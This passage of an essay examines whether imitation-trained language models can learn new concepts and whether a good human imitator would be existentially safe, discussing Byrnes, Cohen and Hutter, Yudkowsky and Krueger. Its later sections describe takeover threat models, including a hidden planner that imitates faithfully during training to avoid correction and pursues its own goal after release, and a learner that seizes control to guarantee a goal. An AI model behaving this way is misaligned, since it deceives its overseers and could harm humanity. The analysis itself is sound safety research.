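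He illustrates this with a thought experiment in which developers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training text. After training, they put linear algebra textbooks into the model's context and ask hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail, because the ideas depend on one another. To understand eigenvectors, the lists of numbers that a matrix only rescales, a reader must first understand how a matrix multiplies a list. A student who works through the book for weeks has learned chapter one thoroughly by the time she reaches chapter five, whereas the model processes both chapters with the same weights.

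Others in the online discussion replied that the model could write notes. A transformer with 100 layers can carry out at most 100 successive stages of computation for each token, but each token it writes goes back in at the first layer, so 1,000 tokens of notes allow up to 100,000 stages. The model could work out what a matrix is, write down an explanation that suits it, and build on that. Byrnes answers that notes only add more text to the textbook. The model still has to interpret them with the same fixed weights, in one pass through the layers for each token it writes. The books already contain good explanations, and having access to those isn't enough to make someone a mathematician.

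Another reply was that stored context might largely substitute for changing the weights. A transformer keeps the internal numbers it computed for earlier tokens, and later tokens can draw on them, so the model would not have to process a concept again each time it came up. But each layer can draw only on stored numbers at its own level, so an idea that took 90 layers to form is available to the last few layers and not to the first. To bring the idea back to the first layer, the model has to write it out in tokens, and each token, chosen from 100,000 possibilities, carries at most about 17 bits of information. The participant who made this reply agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test, but thought that further scaling, or training with rewards, might teach a model to write notes that its early layers could use.

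The dispute depends on how many new ideas a model must combine within a single pass. The limit on depth is real, but the argument doesn't establish whether linear algebra exceeds it. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers on an expert's experiments, and the transformers did copy a way of finding things out, though in a world with only a few variables. Byrnes could reply that this took a few steps, whereas developing a new science takes years.

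Byrnes's conclusion does not cover further training on what a model produces or discovers, which changes its weights. He counts that as a different learning procedure rather than imitation, though he is doubtful about it too. Several participants thought that small additions of this kind would be enough. If so, his point about frozen weights could be correct but matter little in practice.

Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when he wrote, but a related test followed within weeks. In April 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a language model with 13 billion weights trained on English text from before 1931 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Their own report, also titled *Introducing talkie*, describes giving models of this kind Python programming problems, with a few Python functions in the context as examples. The models had up to 100 attempts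 at each problem. One successful answer decodes a message in which every letter has moved five places along the alphabet. The prompt included the encoding function, and the solution closely follows it, with a minus sign in place of a plus.

This shows that a model can use a notation that was absent from its training data, at least for a short problem with a close example at hand. Such a problem doesn't require a series of new concepts that build on one another. The old training text could also include linear algebra, which mathematicians developed in the nineteenth century. *Introducing talkie* warns that later text can leak into such training sets, which would make any success weaker evidence.

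### New theorems and new concepts

Byrnes also remarked that language models, despite their achievements in mathematics, had not produced useful new concepts. They have since advanced considerably in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) lists among them a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, for one special class of objects.

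Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Such a check is strong evidence that the conclusion follows, provided that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem. The other manuscripts have no such check, and OpenAI acknowledges that they could contain errors. By 7 October, mathematicians had had only a day to examine the collection.

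If the main results hold up, these systems can do more than repeat known mathematics. They may still not have produced new concepts, since a proof can settle an old question by combining existing ideas in a way nobody had tried, and Lean checks only that the proof is correct. Better evidence of new concepts would be other mathematicians adopting a definition from one of the manuscripts in their own work, which will take time to emerge.

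The results also don't test the claim about imitation. OpenAI's current models learn from reward as well as from text, and their success might come from the reward. Also, a fixed model that proves a theorem using concepts from its training has not had to learn a new field from its context. The linear algebra experiment would still be worth running.

### Whether a good imitator would be safe

The limits of imitation could make a very capable system safer. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator of humans would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would let everyone die. A system that did both would be an "extremely poor imitation of any human". An advanced imitator should imitate well, so training pushes it away from such behaviour.

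The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that a model able to simulate a person making plans must contain the ability to plan. That part of the model might find that taking control first is the best way to achieve almost any goal, and act accordingly. Cohen and Hutter reply that imitating people requires planning the way people do, fairly well and a bit lazily. A planner that would exploit every resource it could reach would not help a model predict human behaviour.

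They add that a model can form a plan without carrying it out. Suppose the model works out how a person would order computers by email. The planning part returns a list of keystrokes, which the rest of the model uses to predict what the person would type. No computers arrive unless something outside the model carries out the plan. To seize control, the planner would need its own goal and a picture of how its outputs affect the world, and the need to imitate people gives it neither.

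In another version of the objection, a hidden planner understands that it is in training, imitates people faithfully to avoid correction, and pursues its own goal after release. Cohen and Hutter point out that Hubinger and colleagues, who described this danger in 2019, drew their examples from reinforcement learning. In an imitator, the hidden planner's only useful contribution during training would be to approve the output of the part that imitates people, and a constant "yes" would do that equally well. Gradient descent would keep adjusting the planner's weights towards better imitation, and would probably gradually remove its other abilities.

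This reply is the weakest part of Cohen and Hutter's case. It depends on how the network shares weights between its parts, and they acknowledge that it is not conclusive. Experiments on what networks learn also give some reason for caution. In one, a model fine-tuned on narrow examples of insecure code acquired a broad disposition that the loss on those examples didn't reveal. But those were examples of bad behaviour, so the result doesn't show that training on faithful records of ordinary people would create a hidden planner.

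David Krueger, another AI researcher, raised a different worry in 2019. A learner that prefers simple rules might learn to "achieve this goal in the best way" rather than "achieve it as a person would", because the first rule is often simpler. The best way to guarantee a goal might include taking control of everything that could interfere. Earlier experiments make this worry somewhat plausible, since networks often settled on whichever rule was simplest to represent.

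Cohen and Hutter answer that the rule has to fit all of the data. People fall short of the optimum in most of what they do, so the model needs a description of human behaviour anyway. The rule "act as a person would, except in these situations, where you should act optimally" is longer than the same rule without the exception. And if the best way to achieve a goal includes seizing control of the world, no record of human behaviour shows anyone achieving a goal in the best way, even in very careful work such as designing a computer chip.

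The reply is convincing for situations like those in the records but weaker for new ones, as the cloned drivers showed. An imitator that drifts into unfamiliar situations may stop behaving like a person, but it is then far more likely to fail at its task than to carry out a competent plan for world domination.

Developers can also use an imitator in ways that make it less like any individual. Always choosing the most probable action made the chess clones stronger than any of their teachers. A million fast copies would have more power than any single person has ever held, even if each copy behaved like an ordinary person. Even if no person has ever taken control of humanity, that is little evidence that such a group could not, although most people's reluctance to let everyone die would still be some reason to think the group safe.

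Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to systems trained to be as human-like as possible. They think reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term are much more dangerous, and want regulators to restrict those agents without burdening imitators. Today's frontier language models fall outside the argument because developers train them further with rewards. AlphaGo Zero and Diplodocus also fall outside it because they learned from winning. A developer who adds rewards to make an imitator more capable can no longer rely on its resemblance to people as a reason to think it safe.
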